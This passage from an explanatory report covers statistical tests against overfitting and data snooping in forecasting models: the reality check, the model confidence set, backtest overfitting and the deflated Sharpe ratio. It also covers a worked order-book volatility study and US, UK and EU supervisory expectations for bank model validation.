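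4. Find the largest change, T* = max √n × (f̄ₘ* − f̄ₘ). Subtracting the original average imitates a world in which no model has any skill.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The p-value is the share of resamples in which T* is at least as large as T.

The best of 20 coin-flippers, with an accuracy of 56%, would have a p-value of about 3% if tested as the only model, but about 45% if the test accounted for choosing the best of 20.

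The reality check loses power when the analyst includes poor, erratic models. These models can't have the best result in the real data, but step 4 puts them level with the others, and they often produce the largest change. Hansen's 2005 version, the test for superior predictive ability, divides each gain by its standard error and discounts models that are clearly bad. Blocks that are too short make the p-value too small because they break up runs of related days.

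Sometimes there is no natural benchmark. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason introduced in 2011, starts with all the models and drops the worst until the data can't separate the rest:

1. For each model, take its average loss minus the average loss of all the models still in the set, and divide by the standard error.
2. Compare the largest of these ratios with its distribution in resampled data.
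3. If the ratio is significant, drop that model and start again. Otherwise stop.

At the 90% level, the model confidence set includes the best model at least 90% of the time in large samples. With little data, the set may include nearly every model, so a vendor's claim that its model "survived" means little unless several others were eliminated. The set can also consist entirely of bad models, because the procedure only compares them with one another.

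### Backtest overfitting and the deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu proposed a measure of whether picking the winner of a backtest is worth anything. Their probability of backtest overfitting uses the daily results of every model tried:

1. Cut the period into an even number of blocks, such as 16.
2. Choose half of the blocks for selection and keep the other half for testing. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
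3. For each way, find the best of the N models on the selection half and its rank on the test half, where 1 is the worst and N the best.
4. Calculate ω = rank/(N + 1) and λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)). λ is zero if the winner is only average in the test.
5. The probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which λ is zero or less.

The probability of overfitting is around 50% for models that guess at random, and also for models that are all equally good, since the winner is a matter of luck in both cases. A high figure therefore doesn't prove that the models are useless. A low figure can also mislead, because a model with leaked data will win on both halves and the probability will be close to zero. The selection half can include later dates than the test half, so the measure doesn't detect drift.

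The deflated Sharpe ratio, by Bailey and López de Prado in 2014, applies the same caution to profits. It estimates the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above zero, given the number of trials. The first step is the Sharpe ratio that the best of N useless strategies would be expected to show:

SR₀ = √v × [(1 − g) × Z(1 − 1/N) + g × Z(1 − 1/(N × e))]

In this formula v is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, g is 0.577, e is 2.718, and Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With T returns, the deflated Sharpe ratio is then:

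DSR = Φ((SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1)/4 × SR²))

Φ is the normal distribution function, s is the skewness of the returns and k is their kurtosis. All the Sharpe ratios are per day, not per year.

According to Zhang's formula, a forecaster with 55% accuracy could have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.2, or 0.076 a day. Suppose the backtest covers five years, or 1,250 days, the returns have a skewness of −0.5 and a kurtosis of 6, and the trials vary only by chance.

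| Trials | Annual Sharpe ratio expected from luck | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.6% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 77% |
| 100 | 1.14 | 55% |

Changing only the number of trials takes the same backtest from near-certainty to little better than a coin toss. But the developer has to supply that number, and may have forgotten some trials or left them out. The reality check and the probability of overfitting also depend on the developer disclosing every trial. The deflated Sharpe ratio also treats daily returns as independent, so it is too high for strategies whose returns come in runs. An outsider who doesn't know the number of trials can still ask for a test on data from after the model was finished.

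### An example of a full protocol

*Latent Continuum of Regimes in Limit Order Book Dynamics* (Thawait, October 2026) combines most of these precautions. It uses four years of data on futures on the EURO STOXX 50 share index. A limit order book lists the offers to buy and sell at each price. Thawait condenses 15 variables from the order book into one stress index and uses it to forecast volatility over periods from 30 seconds to an hour, and for the next day.

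The protocol works as follows:

- Each model trains on all the completed earlier years and forecasts the next one. The first day of each test year is left out as an embargo.
- Rescaling, the construction of the stress index and the choice of settings use only the training years.
- A forecast counts only if its whole target period falls within the same trading session and the same test year.
- The benchmark is a regression of future volatility on current volatility, fitted to the same cases. The main result is the gain in R² over this persistence forecast.
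- Intraday targets overlap, so Thawait estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole days, with the same days for every model.
- Mincer-Zarnowitz regressions test calibration. Thawait labels a forecast that has skill but fails this test "predictive but miscalibrated".
- For the next day, a model must have a lower loss than the HAR model, win the Diebold-Mariano comparison and stay in the 90% model confidence set.

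The highest R² is 0.7483, for forecasts about ten minutes ahead. Much of a score like this comes from the persistence of volatility. In a simpler comparison for the next 45-second window, current volatility alone had an R² of 0.52, and adding the stress index and its recent movements raised it to 0.55. For the next day, the order-book variables did not reliably improve on HAR in any of the tests, a result that a vendor could have left out by publishing only the highest R².

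The study also shows that a model that fits the past too closely can forecast worse. Thawait divided market conditions into 4, 8, 16 and then 27 regimes. In one version of the 30-second data, the share of in-sample variation in volatility that the regimes explained rose from 0.09 to 0.26. On later data, the gain over persistence fell from 0.039 with 4 regimes to −0.081 with 27.

A one-day embargo is enough here because no intraday target lasts more than an hour, but it would be far too short for the 20-day targets in the earlier example. Other parts of the protocol are weaker. One check scrambles the order of the training data to see whether the model's apparent skill disappears, but with only five scrambles the smallest possible p-value is one in six. Thawait also excludes about 19% of the time windows as unusual or unsuitable. Most of these are fixed periods such as the first and last half-hour,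 but some exclusions use thresholds calculated from the whole day's data, which a trader at noon wouldn't have had. The test covers three years and one futures contract, and Thawait leaves open whether the results hold in other markets.

### What supervisors ask of validation

SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, was the main US document on checking bank models until 17 April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). On the same day, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, withdrew its own version and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

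The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is short and general. Its main points on testing are these:

- Developers may test a model out-of-sample and "out-of-time", meaning on a later period, and compare it with alternatives. How rigorous the tests should be depends on how complex the model is and how much the bank relies on it.
- Validation normally comes before first use, and people independent enough to object should carry it out.
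- Outcomes analysis compares forecasts with what happened, for example through backtesting. If the errors are outside the bank's own limits, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.
- Monitoring continues after approval, because products, customers and markets change.

The agencies don't prescribe a statistical test or set a minimum accuracy or R². They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they say a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for not following it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The Basel multipliers for VaR exceedances are much stricter because they automatically raise a bank's capital requirement.

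Even if a vendor keeps its code, data and method secret, the agencies consider it sound practice for a bank that buys its forecasts to understand the model's design, data and performance, and to keep comparing its output with outcomes. An accuracy percentage and an R² from a brochure would cover only a small part of that.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it doesn't apply to a language model that forecasts share prices from the news. On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a separate framework for its examiners, which covers such systems under the name "Super Intelligence". The framework (OCC, 2026) has sections on testing, performance monitoring and vendors, and suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm. It creates no new expectations for banks, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of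 Super Intelligence* (2026).

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, set out its expectations in a statement called SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement covers banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, and independent validation is one of its five principles. Like the US agencies, the authority leaves the choice of statistical tests mostly to the banks.

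EU law requires a bank that estimates its own default probabilities to compare them regularly with the actual default rate in each rating grade, which tests calibration. Suppose a grade has 1,000 borrowers and a forecast default rate of 1%. If the forecast were right and defaults were independent, 16 or more defaults would occur in only about 5% of years. But borrowers default together in a recession, so 16 defaults are then weaker evidence against the model than they would otherwise be.
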